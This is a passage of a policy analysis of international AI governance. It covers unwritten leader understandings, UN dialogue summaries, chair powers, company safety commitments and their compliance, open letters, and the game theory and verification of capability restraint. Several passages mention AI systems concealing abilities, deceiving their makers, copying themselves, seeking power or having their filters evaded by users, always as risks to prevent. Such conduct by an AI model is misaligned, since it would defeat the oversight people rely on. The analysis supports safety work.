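Neither government put the Trump-Xi understanding on human control of military AI into its written statements, so the public has only Bessent's account of it.

Leaders who leave an understanding unwritten don't have to argue over definitions, such as which decisions count as military or whether an officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is really taking part. Neither government has to defend the wording to its own armed forces, and either can later describe the conversation differently.

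That flexibility leaves officials with little to carry out. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he agreed with the understanding but wanted clear limits specifying which decisions humans must make. Without them, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also thought researchers still lacked concrete scenarios of how AI errors might start or prolong a war. Such scenarios would help negotiators decide what to write.

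Unwritten promises sometimes hold. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey, provided that Moscow did not present this as part of the deal. The missiles were gone by the following April. But that promise was specific, and Soviet leaders could check whether it had been kept. Neither China nor the United States can easily find out how much the other's commanders rely on software.

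Joe Biden and Xi Jinping put a narrower understanding in writing in November 2024. According to the White House's account of their meeting in Peru, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions, which may be why it was never written down.

### The chair's summary

A chair can also publish an account of the meeting on the chair's own authority. Participants cannot block it because it does not need their approval. In 2018, APEC's leaders failed for the first time to adopt a declaration. Papua New Guinea, the host, planned a chair's statement instead, and its foreign minister blamed the competing ambitions of the United States and China for the difficulty, according to Gazeta.ru's *Reuters* (2018).

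The UN planned its Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a discussion. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, then published a summary. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the summary covers "emerging areas of convergence" and records calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills.

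Recording a call for a measure is useful because it commits nobody. Co-chairs could note "calls for a pause in frontier training" without any government supporting one. Delegations that wanted the pause could then quote a UN document, and the others could point out that they never agreed to it. The wording would not show how much support the idea has.

In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab gave the Dialogue a mixed review. They liked that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, that civil society sent more submissions than any other stakeholder group, and that the co-chairs asked participants how the Dialogue should work and what it could add to existing initiatives.

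Their main complaint was about accountability. Participants discussed concentrated power and corporate responsibility but seldom identified who was responsible for particular harms, and they largely left out warfare and domestic surveillance. The UN had no authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments. The United States, which has the leading developers, stayed away, and this also limits what "convergence" can mean.

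Aneja and Gupta want the next session, in New York in May 2027, to move towards mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines for harms that researchers have already documented. They are right that more discussion of these harms will not achieve much. But governments tolerate a summary they cannot edit because it places no obligations on them. If it did, they would insist on approving every line, and each could again veto the text. Another of their proposals avoids this problem. The Dialogue could give regulators and campaigners practical tools, such as procurement standards and ways to report incidents, which governments could adopt one at a time.

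### What the chair controls

The political scientist Jonas Tallberg studied the role of chairs in European Union negotiations, world trade talks and UN environmental conferences. In *The Power of the Chair* (2010), he argues that states give a chair authority because they negotiate badly without one. Governments crowd the agenda with proposals and hide how much they would concede. A chair can hear their limits in private, manage the agenda and suggest a compromise. It can also use these advantages to steer the talks towards the agreement it prefers.

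Private information matters in the package deal because either party might exaggerate its losses. A might claim that it would lose three points from access instead of one, hoping for a stronger restraint clause in return. B might claim that it would lose four points from restraint instead of two. If they believed each other, they would conclude that neither would gain from the package, and the talks might end. A chair who had heard the true numbers from each could propose the package with some confidence.

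Chairs also choose when to show a draft. Viet published his draft early at the nuclear treaty conference to leave time for bargaining. A late draft is more awkward to refuse, but cautious diplomats may object simply because they have no instructions on it.

None of this lets a chair impose a text under consensus. China prepared the Shenzhen meeting for a year, helped write the first draft and chose the title, yet it could not keep the usual name for AI in the passage on risks. Tallberg argues that a chair can influence which outcome is chosen from those the parties would accept, and in Shenzhen they would accept very little on AI.

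The United States chairs the G20 in 2026. By early December, G20 leaders had produced no text comparable to the Shenzhen Outlook, because their summit in Miami was not due until the middle of the month. Their ministers had already endorsed the Carolina Principles, so the United States could start from language that every member had accepted. If the American draft uses "SI", the other governments will have to ask for a change this time.

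### Does ambiguity only postpone the dispute?

Critics of constructive ambiguity argue that it postpones the parties' dispute and adds a new one about what they agreed. UN Security Council Resolution 242 supports their argument. After the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours, the Council unanimously called for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text does not say "the territories" or "all territories". Israel read the wording as leaving room to keep some land, while Arab governments read it as requiring a full withdrawal and could cite the French version, "des territoires occupés". Almost sixty years later, governments still disagree about what the resolution requires.

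The resolution still helped, since Egypt and Israel built on it in the 1979 treaty that returned the Sinai peninsula to Egypt. But they had to negotiate the border themselves. The two sides in the West Bank dispute never reached such a bargain, and the missing word has not settled any of it for them.

Defenders of ambiguous wording reply that it can keep people talking until their positions change. Negotiators of Northern Ireland's 1998 Good Friday Agreement could not agree that the Irish Republican Army (IRA) must disarm before its political allies entered government. The parties instead undertook to "use any influence they may have" to achieve disarmament within two years. Unionists could read this as a deadline, and republicans as a promise to try. The deadline passed, and the dispute over disarmament repeatedly brought down the new government. In 2005 an independent commission confirmed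 that the IRA had put its weapons beyond use, and two years later the parties that had been furthest apart agreed to govern together.

That outcome depended not only on clever wording but also on a government the parties wanted to share and outside inspectors whose findings could eventually settle the argument. Governments that endorse an ambiguous AI declaration have neither unless they create them separately. The incident channel is a modest start, because officials who use it would have to work out in practice what counts as serious.

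Delay also does more harm when the thing in dispute keeps changing. The IRA was mostly on ceasefire while politicians argued about its weapons, but developers will go on training more capable models while governments argue about "appropriate action". The Northern Irish compromise took seven years to produce disarmament, and Amodei is worried about what AI agents could do within twelve months. An ambiguous clause therefore hurts supporters of capability restraint more than opponents, who can keep building until somebody settles what the clause means. Ambiguity does less harm in a clause on exchanging test methods, because officials can begin with the tests they agree on.

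## How developers and civil society take part

Developers, scientists and campaigners can influence a declaration without having a vote, though some ways of doing so give them far more say than others.

### Routes for parties without a vote

A government can take an outside expert onto its delegation, as Canada did with campaigners during the talks on the 1997 treaty banning landmines. An adviser hears the private bargaining and can suggest wording while the text is still being negotiated. But the government decides whether to use the suggestion, and it will not want its adviser to criticise it in public while the talks continue.

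Observers can speak for themselves only when the chair and the member states let them, as Russia's objections in the Geneva weapons talks showed. They are also usually absent when delegates settle the last few words in a side room.

Companies can publish their own pledge alongside the governments' text. This gives the host something extra to announce, and the companies do not have to negotiate their wording with dozens of delegations.

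Open letters and scientific statements put pressure on governments. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". The British government announced the Bletchley summit about a week later. It was probably planning the summit already, but the statement made it easier for ministers to talk about catastrophic harm without seeming eccentric.

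Civil society groups have described their own access most fully for the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) says the co-chairs counted 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, whereas press reports gave a much higher figure of 170 countries. Five coalitions of campaign groups then published a joint account, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which praised the co-chairs but said that participants had few chances to engage directly with governments and that women and Indigenous peoples were poorly represented.

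The coalitions' requests for the next session suggest what went wrong. They want help with visas, especially for people from developing countries, and they want the organisers to tell speakers when they are on the list and to make any panel changes at least two weeks ahead. The coalitions have an interest in asking for more access, and they do not count how many people missed the meeting for lack of a visa, but they had little reason to invent a complaint about late panel changes. Civil society groups had already put their views on record in many written submissions, but they had more trouble getting officials to discuss them.

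### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

Developers made their most demanding joint promise at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text and names 16 signatories. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. Zhipu.ai signed even though China's government endorsed neither of the texts that governments issued at Seoul. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

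Each company undertook to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, explaining how it would handle severe risks. The companies promised to:

- assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated;
- explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds;
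- continue developing or deploying a model that reaches a threshold only if they judge that the remaining risk is below it.

If safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is a conditional form of capability restraint. Suppose a developer decides that it would be intolerable for a model to help someone with basic training in biology make a dangerous pathogen, and then finds that a new model can do this. The developer can still release the model if filters reliably block such requests. If users keep getting past the filters and no other safeguard works, the developer has to stop developing or deploying the model.

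Governments promised less than the companies, since the ministers' statement the next day committed nobody to stopping at a threshold. The companies could promise more partly because each would choose its own threshold, run its tests and decide whether its safeguards were good enough. They also reserved the right to change their approach if they publicly explained why. Anthropic, for example, has since changed its policy on pausing.

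### Whether the companies complied

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published policies, ten of them from the original 16 signatories. The six signatories not listed are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The count was still twelve in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed their contents.

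Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management. They adapted standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria and scored every framework against all of them. The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

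| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks, for example with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, for example audits and clear responsibilities | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The researchers scored companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, against a benchmark drawn from industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades. A score of 18% therefore does not mean that a company kept 18% of its Seoul promises. A company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or take more care than its framework describes. The researchers also say that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

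Two of the findings show that the frameworks fall short of what the companies signed in Seoul. The companies had agreed that people inside or outside the company "should" be able to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable test. The companies had also committed to stopping in extreme cases, but most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for steps such as pausing development.

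Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks have also become weaker when revised, without a clear justification. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking their own rules.

Developers' record on other voluntary promises is uneven. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to let the British government test models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet given the AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Companies also made eight commitments to the Biden White House, starting in 2023. Researchers who scored their public record gave OpenAI 83% and Apple 13%. They found companies especially weak at showing that they protect their model weights, the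 files a thief would need to run a model.

The law has begun to give the frameworks more force. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must submit a framework to the European AI Office. California requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own. These rules could encourage companies to take their promises seriously, but they also reward vagueness, because a company cannot easily violate a framework that says it "may consider" a pause.

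### The New Delhi commitments and the White House accord

Companies pledged much less at the next summit. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* reports that on 19 February 2026, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere joined four Indian developers in announcing the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. In the Indian minister's version, quoted in Rediff's *AI Impact Commitments in New Delhi*, the first commitment was to share "anonymised and aggregated insights" into how people use AI, to help governments make policy on jobs and skills. The second was to improve how companies evaluate models across languages and cultures.

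Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) discusses these under the heading "A pair of safety commitments", which overstates how much they address safety. The second could help with safety, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Tamil. But neither covers severe risks or sets out when a developer should hold back a model.

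The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is closer in subject to the Seoul commitments. Donald Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
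2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

This fills a gap, since seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on internal audit. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the end of January 2027.

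The accord does not specify what should happen if the auditor finds that a model is too dangerous. It sets no threshold and contains no promise to stop, although five of the six companies had made one in Seoul. It also creates no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common auditor or testing method. Each company could therefore hire a different firm to test for different things, and the public would struggle to compare the results.

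| | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 | White House, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main promise | Publish a framework with risk thresholds | Share usage data; test in more languages | Four layers of controls and audits |
| Promise to stop? | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep risk below the company's threshold | No | No |
| Who checks? | Mostly the company, with some disclosure to the public and its home government | No outside checker announced | An external auditor chosen by the company, and a committee of its board |
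| Who is missing? | Most Chinese developers | xAI, Mistral AI and Chinese developers, judging by the published list | Microsoft, Amazon and every developer outside the US |

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that the accord's controls do not seem to apply to the wider AI industry. The accord therefore gives little reassurance to a developer that worries about being undercut by less careful rivals.

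For people drafting international declarations, the accord's wording may matter more than its effect on the signatories. By signing it, the American president endorsed external audits of frontier models and the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A drafter who wants a testing clause could copy the sentence on auditors and ask American negotiators to explain any objection.

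### Letters that ask governments for restraint

The signatories of the company pledges make promises about their own conduct. Those who sign open letters can demand much more, because they are usually asking someone else to act.

| Text | What it asks for | What it would limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | "An international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026 | "Universally unacceptable risks" |
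| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | "A prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Restraint in the pace of AI development | The speed of progress, rather than a fixed level of capability |
| The five coalitions' report, July 2026 | "Clear prohibitions or moratoria" | AI systems and uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights |

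More than 200 public figures signed the Global Call, including Nobel laureates and some senior employees of the leading developers. They wanted the red lines to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", but the call does not specify those lines. It could lead to deployment controls, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, or to capability restraint, such as a ban on systems that can copy themselves. People who disagree about which kind of limit matters can therefore sign the same text, as delegations do when they use constructive ambiguity. By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on red lines.

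The superintelligence statement is clearer about its target, but nobody can test whether a system outperforms all humans until someone has built it. To enforce the ban, a government would need an earlier signal, such as the computing power used in training, and would have to set a limit. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in", so the government would also have to decide how many scientists must agree to make a consensus.

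Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from employees in the industry, and Dario Amodei used its phrase in his essay two months later. Such endorsements help campaigners because governments can no longer assume that every leading developer will fight a slowdown. But an endorsement requires little of a company until a government acts. A letter about pace also raises the question of how to measure progress well enough to say that a developer is making it too quickly, which is as hard to answer as how to define superintelligence.

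The coalitions instead tied their list to human rights law and to a General Assembly resolution that states adopted in 2024. Most of their examples are uses, such as mass biometric surveillance and social scoring. They also included AI systems that meaningfully add to the threat from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which could restrict a model's abilities as well as its use. Quoting the resolution makes it harder for a delegation to dismiss the request as radical, but states that accepted a general sentence in 2024 may not accept the coalitions' examples.

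### How scientists from rival countries agree

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The planning committee included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as well as Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences contributed to the resulting document, the *Singapore Consensus* (2025).

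The committee began with a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and existing research plans. Participants commented on it in writing and in person, and the committee revised it over several rounds to keep the points on which researchers broadly agreed. Participants contributed as individuals, so they didn't need approval from a ministry or an employer. The drafters also avoided a dispute over terminology by stating that their definitions applied only to this document and were no better than others.

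They looked for research that competitors can share without losing much. They compared this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on aviation safety. For instance, a better test of whether a model conceals its abilities would help both an American and a Chinese laboratory without revealing how to build a stronger model.

The participants reached agreement by leaving out policy research. They could agree that scientists should study risk thresholds without settling how high the thresholds should be, who should enforce them or whether anyone should slow AI development. They acknowledged that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient.

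Participants from 13 countries updated the document at a second meeting in May 2026. They included people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, none of which appeared among the contributors in 2025. Policy research was still excluded, though less clearly than before. The new priorities include defining usable red lines for loss of control and developing hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping their commitments. Governments would need both the red lines and the hardware to agree on capability restraint, so the scientists are doing some of the groundwork for an agreement without recommending restraint.

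A Chinese-organised project shows how policy positions can make a joint text harder for some developers to sign. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge contributed to the 2025 Singapore document and later that year led a report for the World Internet Conference. In it, Zeng and colleagues proposed a global system of AI governance centred on the UN and criticised export controls and "technological blockades". These are familiar Chinese positions. The listed contributors include Alibaba Cloud and Tencent but none of the leading American developers. The organiser may have deterred them as much as the subject did, but American companies would have found such a text awkward to sign in any case.

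The International Dialogues on AI Safety have made more progress on policy with a smaller group. Since October 2023 they have brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists, including several who also worked on the Singapore document. In Beijing in March 2024 the participants agreed on five red lines. No AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Nor should any system seek undue power, substantially help people develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently deceive its makers about its ability to do these things.

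Several of these red lines limit what a system is able to do, so they would apply even if the developer never released it. The scientists also called for governments to register large training runs, and at a later meeting in Venice they asked for research on verification. They could be this specific because most of them did not have to defend a government's position or a company's product plans. They left out the questions that divide their governments most, such as American chip controls and which country should be allowed to lead. Negotiators can borrow the red lines but will still have to deal with those questions.

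### Do developers weaken the texts?

Many campaigners think developers should be kept at a distance, because companies that profit from weak rules will argue for them. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI lobbied EU officials in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk by default, and the final AI Act does not do so, although other companies and some governments wanted the same. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* argues that private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough". The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty goes further and requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests.

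The record of the AI summits fits this account poorly. In Seoul the companies, unlike the ministers, promised to stop in some circumstances. Later declarations contained less about safety mainly because governments and hosts changed. Companies may have influenced those governments in private, and a company can more easily make a promise it writes itself than one others can enforce. But keeping developers away from a summit would not have changed what the Trump administration or the Indian government wanted from it.

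Defenders of the developers' role reply that texts written without them would be impossible to carry out. Mondaq notes that the companies have technical knowledge that regulators may lack, and that detailed rules could soon become outdated. For example, a clause that requires developers to report serious incidents within three days is useless if their logs do not record what an agent did. Governments found industry knowledge valuable under the Montreal Protocol, whose technical panels include experts from companies that know which substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals work.

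This is a good reason to consult developers, but not to let them decide how much risk is acceptable. A company's engineers may know best whether a test can detect that a model helps with making a pathogen. They have no special authority on how much of that help the public should tolerate, and their employer loses money if the public should tolerate none. Governments can also get technical advice from state testing institutes, academics and former employees, though they often depend on the companies for access to the newest models. The frameworks that followed the Seoul summit show the danger of letting companies both advise and decide, since the companies chose both the tests and the thresholds, and many of the thresholds cannot be measured.

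## What agreement on capability restraint would require

Restraint clauses are harder to agree on than deployment controls, mainly because a government loses much more if it is the only one to keep the promise. If two governments agree to test every frontier model before release and one secretly skips the tests, the other loses a few weeks on each model. If they agree to stop training at a certain level and one secretly continues, the other may lose a lead it can never regain.

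Even a limit that everyone obeys could shift the balance of power. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, explains that a state might refuse a deal that benefits it because it fears its partner will gain more and use the added strength to extract concessions. The partner can't credibly promise not to do this. Threats of retaliation sustain many agreements, but they don't help here because by then the weaker state may be unable to retaliate.

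The danger is also uncertain, and a government that doubts it sees only what it would lose by holding back. Governments that agree about the danger still have to decide where to stop, without an agreed measure of capability. The industry employees who called for a slower pace had the same difficulty.

### A game of racing and restraint

A simple game shows how the danger changes the problem. Governments A and B each choose to race or hold back. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

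| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If government B holds back, government A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a declaration that binds nobody would not change either government's choice.

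Now suppose both governments come to believe that the winner of a race might lose control of what it builds, which lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2. Joint restraint is then stable, because each government does better by holding back if the other does. But joint racing is also stable, since a government that holds back alone still gets 0.

A's choice now depends on how much it trusts B. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A should hold back only if p is above one half. If racing while B holds back were worth 2.8 instead of 2, A would need to be more than 83% sure of B. A declaration could help in this second game, because each government wants to keep the promise as long as it believes the other will.

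Parties that fear disaster still need to trust each other. Fear makes joint racing less attractive, but it also makes holding back alone worse, since a runaway system built by B would harm A too. If both payoffs fall by half a point, A still has reason to hold back only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

### When a moratorium would serve a state's interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller model to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which published the call to prohibit superintelligence.

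The model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each either races or pauses to make its work safe. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and the loser gets less, down to 0 if the winner takes everything. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe in which both states lose C. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, and the improvement matters more when both are confident about what it takes to build superintelligence.

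The result depends on how large the states think C is. For a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, the paper's formulas give these outcomes:

| | The states are level | The frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Both pause or both race, depending on trust | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
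| Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

If the states are level, a joint pause can hold once each thinks catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, a low threshold for anyone who takes extinction seriously. But if they think it would be between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, a state that expects its rival to race will race too, so the two are in the second game above. If one state is far ahead, trust is no longer the problem, but the laggard may see the frontrunner's caution as a chance to overtake.

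A joint pause is easier to sustain when losing the race is less bad. If the loser keeps 0.3 of the prize instead of nothing, the lowest cost at which a pause can hold falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling the technical uncertainty has almost the same effect. An agreement to share the benefits of AI could therefore support restraint, provided the loser believed it would be honored.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers, but they acknowledge that median forecasts of human extinction are nearer 5%. Using 5% instead raises the lowest cost for a joint pause between level states from 1.6 to 2.9. Amodei objects to treating AI as a gamble with fixed odds, arguing that the risk depends on how developers build and govern it. On his view, a state might prefer to race more carefully, an option the model leaves out.

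The pause in the model is also only a delay. States that pause can still win, and a joint pause ends with one of them holding a safe superintelligence. If restraint instead meant that nobody ever built one and both states got nothing, a state would be tempted to build one alone unless it rated the harm from a catastrophe above about 5.7. The model therefore gives much stronger support for a careful delay than for a permanent ban.

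Finally, in the model, both states have the same view of C, whereas Trump has called the danger a hoax and some of the people building AI think it could be catastrophic. The paper argues that governments are growing more worried, but its evidence is mostly letters, polls and government actions from 2023 and 2024, including the Biden order on AI safety, which Trump has since revoked. The attacks by AI agents in 2026 are better evidence of rising concern, though neither Washington nor Beijing moved towards restraint in response.

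### What outsiders could check

Governments have little reason to trust each other if cheating is easy to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could tell whether others were obeying a ban on certain AI research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence. Data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research that leave much of a physical trace.

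| What a clause might limit | What outsiders could check today |
| --- | --- |
| Construction of very large data centres | Mostly, from satellite images, power supplies and chip sales |
| Computing power used in one training run | Only with access to the data centre or its records |
| What a released model can do | Largely, by testing it, though it may conceal some abilities |
| What an unreleased model can do | Only if the developer lets testers in |
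| Research into better training methods | Not reliably, if the work needs only a few chips |

The last row poses the greatest difficulty for a lasting halt. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Cheats would become easier to detect as they approached a frontier model, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes far more chips.

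Scher lists 28 ways to monitor research or discourage cheating. Some have good precedents. The American nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any site in a member country at short notice, although no state has yet requested such a visit. Other methods are untried or unpleasant, such as polygraphs and software that monitors researchers' work devices. Scher accepts that some of the 28 aren't ready and others may prove undesirable.

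Inspectors would need to monitor relatively few people, since Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance the frontier. But if AI systems take over the research, inspectors would have to look for copies of software, which are much harder to find than people.

### Computing power or tested capability

A limit on computing power is easier to write than a limit on capability. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often learn what a model can do only after a developer has trained or even released it. A developer can state in advance how much computing power it will use. A high threshold also exempts most developers, since only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. Belfield proposes rewarding countries that accept oversight with access to advanced chips, which could form half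 of a package deal.

Computing power is only a proxy for capability, so a cap on it would not hold capability fixed. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every year. After three years, a model trained at the cap would be as capable as one that needs eight times as much computing power today. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even a cap below what developers commonly use would not stop progress. The parties could lower the cap every year, but they would have to negotiate each reduction.

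A capability threshold, which comes closer to what people fear, might forbid any system that can copy itself to outside computers or carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. According to Finke, nobody has specified levels of capability in a way that a determined developer couldn't game, and governments may disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict. A developer could also cross such a threshold before anyone noticed.

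Drafters could use computing power to determine which training runs need inspection, and tests at fixed points during training to determine whether a run may continue. Testing during training would catch dangerous abilities earlier than a test before release, but the developer would have to give outsiders access before the model was finished. Governments have been slow to require this even of their own companies.

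### Triggers and matching promises

Governments that reject a limit today might accept one that starts only if something happens. A clause could read:

> If testers appointed by the parties find that any model can copy itself to outside computers without human help, all parties will halt the training of more capable models for six months.

Disagreement about the danger makes it difficult to agree on an immediate limit, but it can make it easier to agree on one that takes effect only at a set capability threshold. A sceptical government that sees a 10% chance of reaching the threshold would expect to bear only a tenth of the limit's burden. It can sign the same clause as a worried government, which values the limit because it thinks it will probably apply.

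The sceptic's calculation changes once the testers report such a model, because the government then has to accept all the losses from a halt or break its word. The parties therefore need to agree in advance who runs the tests, what counts as a positive result and how long the halt lasts. The clause should also bind everyone, not just the developer whose model reached the threshold, because otherwise the leading developer would have a reason not to test its models. Washington and Beijing could report the result through their new channel for reporting incidents, if they get it working.

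A government can also promise to hold back only as long as the others do. In the original game, a government that holds back while its rival races gets 0. If it can see the rival racing and immediately resume racing itself, it gets 1, the same as if it had raced from the beginning, and the rival gets 1 instead of 4. If both governments made this promise, it would support joint restraint even without fear of disaster lowering the value of racing alone.

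Joint restraint lasts only if the parties detect cheating soon enough. If the rival races unnoticed for a quarter of the period, it gets 4 for that quarter and 1 for the rest, an average of 1.75, which is less than the 3 it would get from joint restraint. The rival gains from cheating only if it stays hidden for more than two-thirds of the period. With AI, detection may need to come sooner than this arithmetic implies, because a few months of undetected progress might produce a lead that the honest side can't make up.

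Matching promises can also leave everyone waiting for someone else to start. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only once countries with at least two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals had joined. An AI agreement could take effect on a fixed date after every country with a frontier developer had endorsed it. That would let either the United States or China keep it from taking effect, but restraint without either of them would achieve little.

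### How the restraint would end

Governments will be more willing to accept a limit if they can see how it ends. Finke surveys arms control and environmental treaties and finds that none of them sets specific criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has served its purpose. They mostly set out how a state may leave early. His paper, presented at a workshop in July 2026, rates several conditions for relaxing a cap on computing power.

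| Condition for relaxing the limit | Does it track the risk? | Can the parties verify it? | Does it leave states free to choose? | Is there precedent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
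| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |

The limit is meant to allow progress on safety, so that progress would be the best condition for lifting it, if anyone could define it. Finke considers letting a council of experts decide, but governments might not want to hand the decision to people who weigh the risks differently. Waiting for a period without incidents is simpler, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident, and a lack of incidents with today's models would be little evidence of what stronger ones would do.

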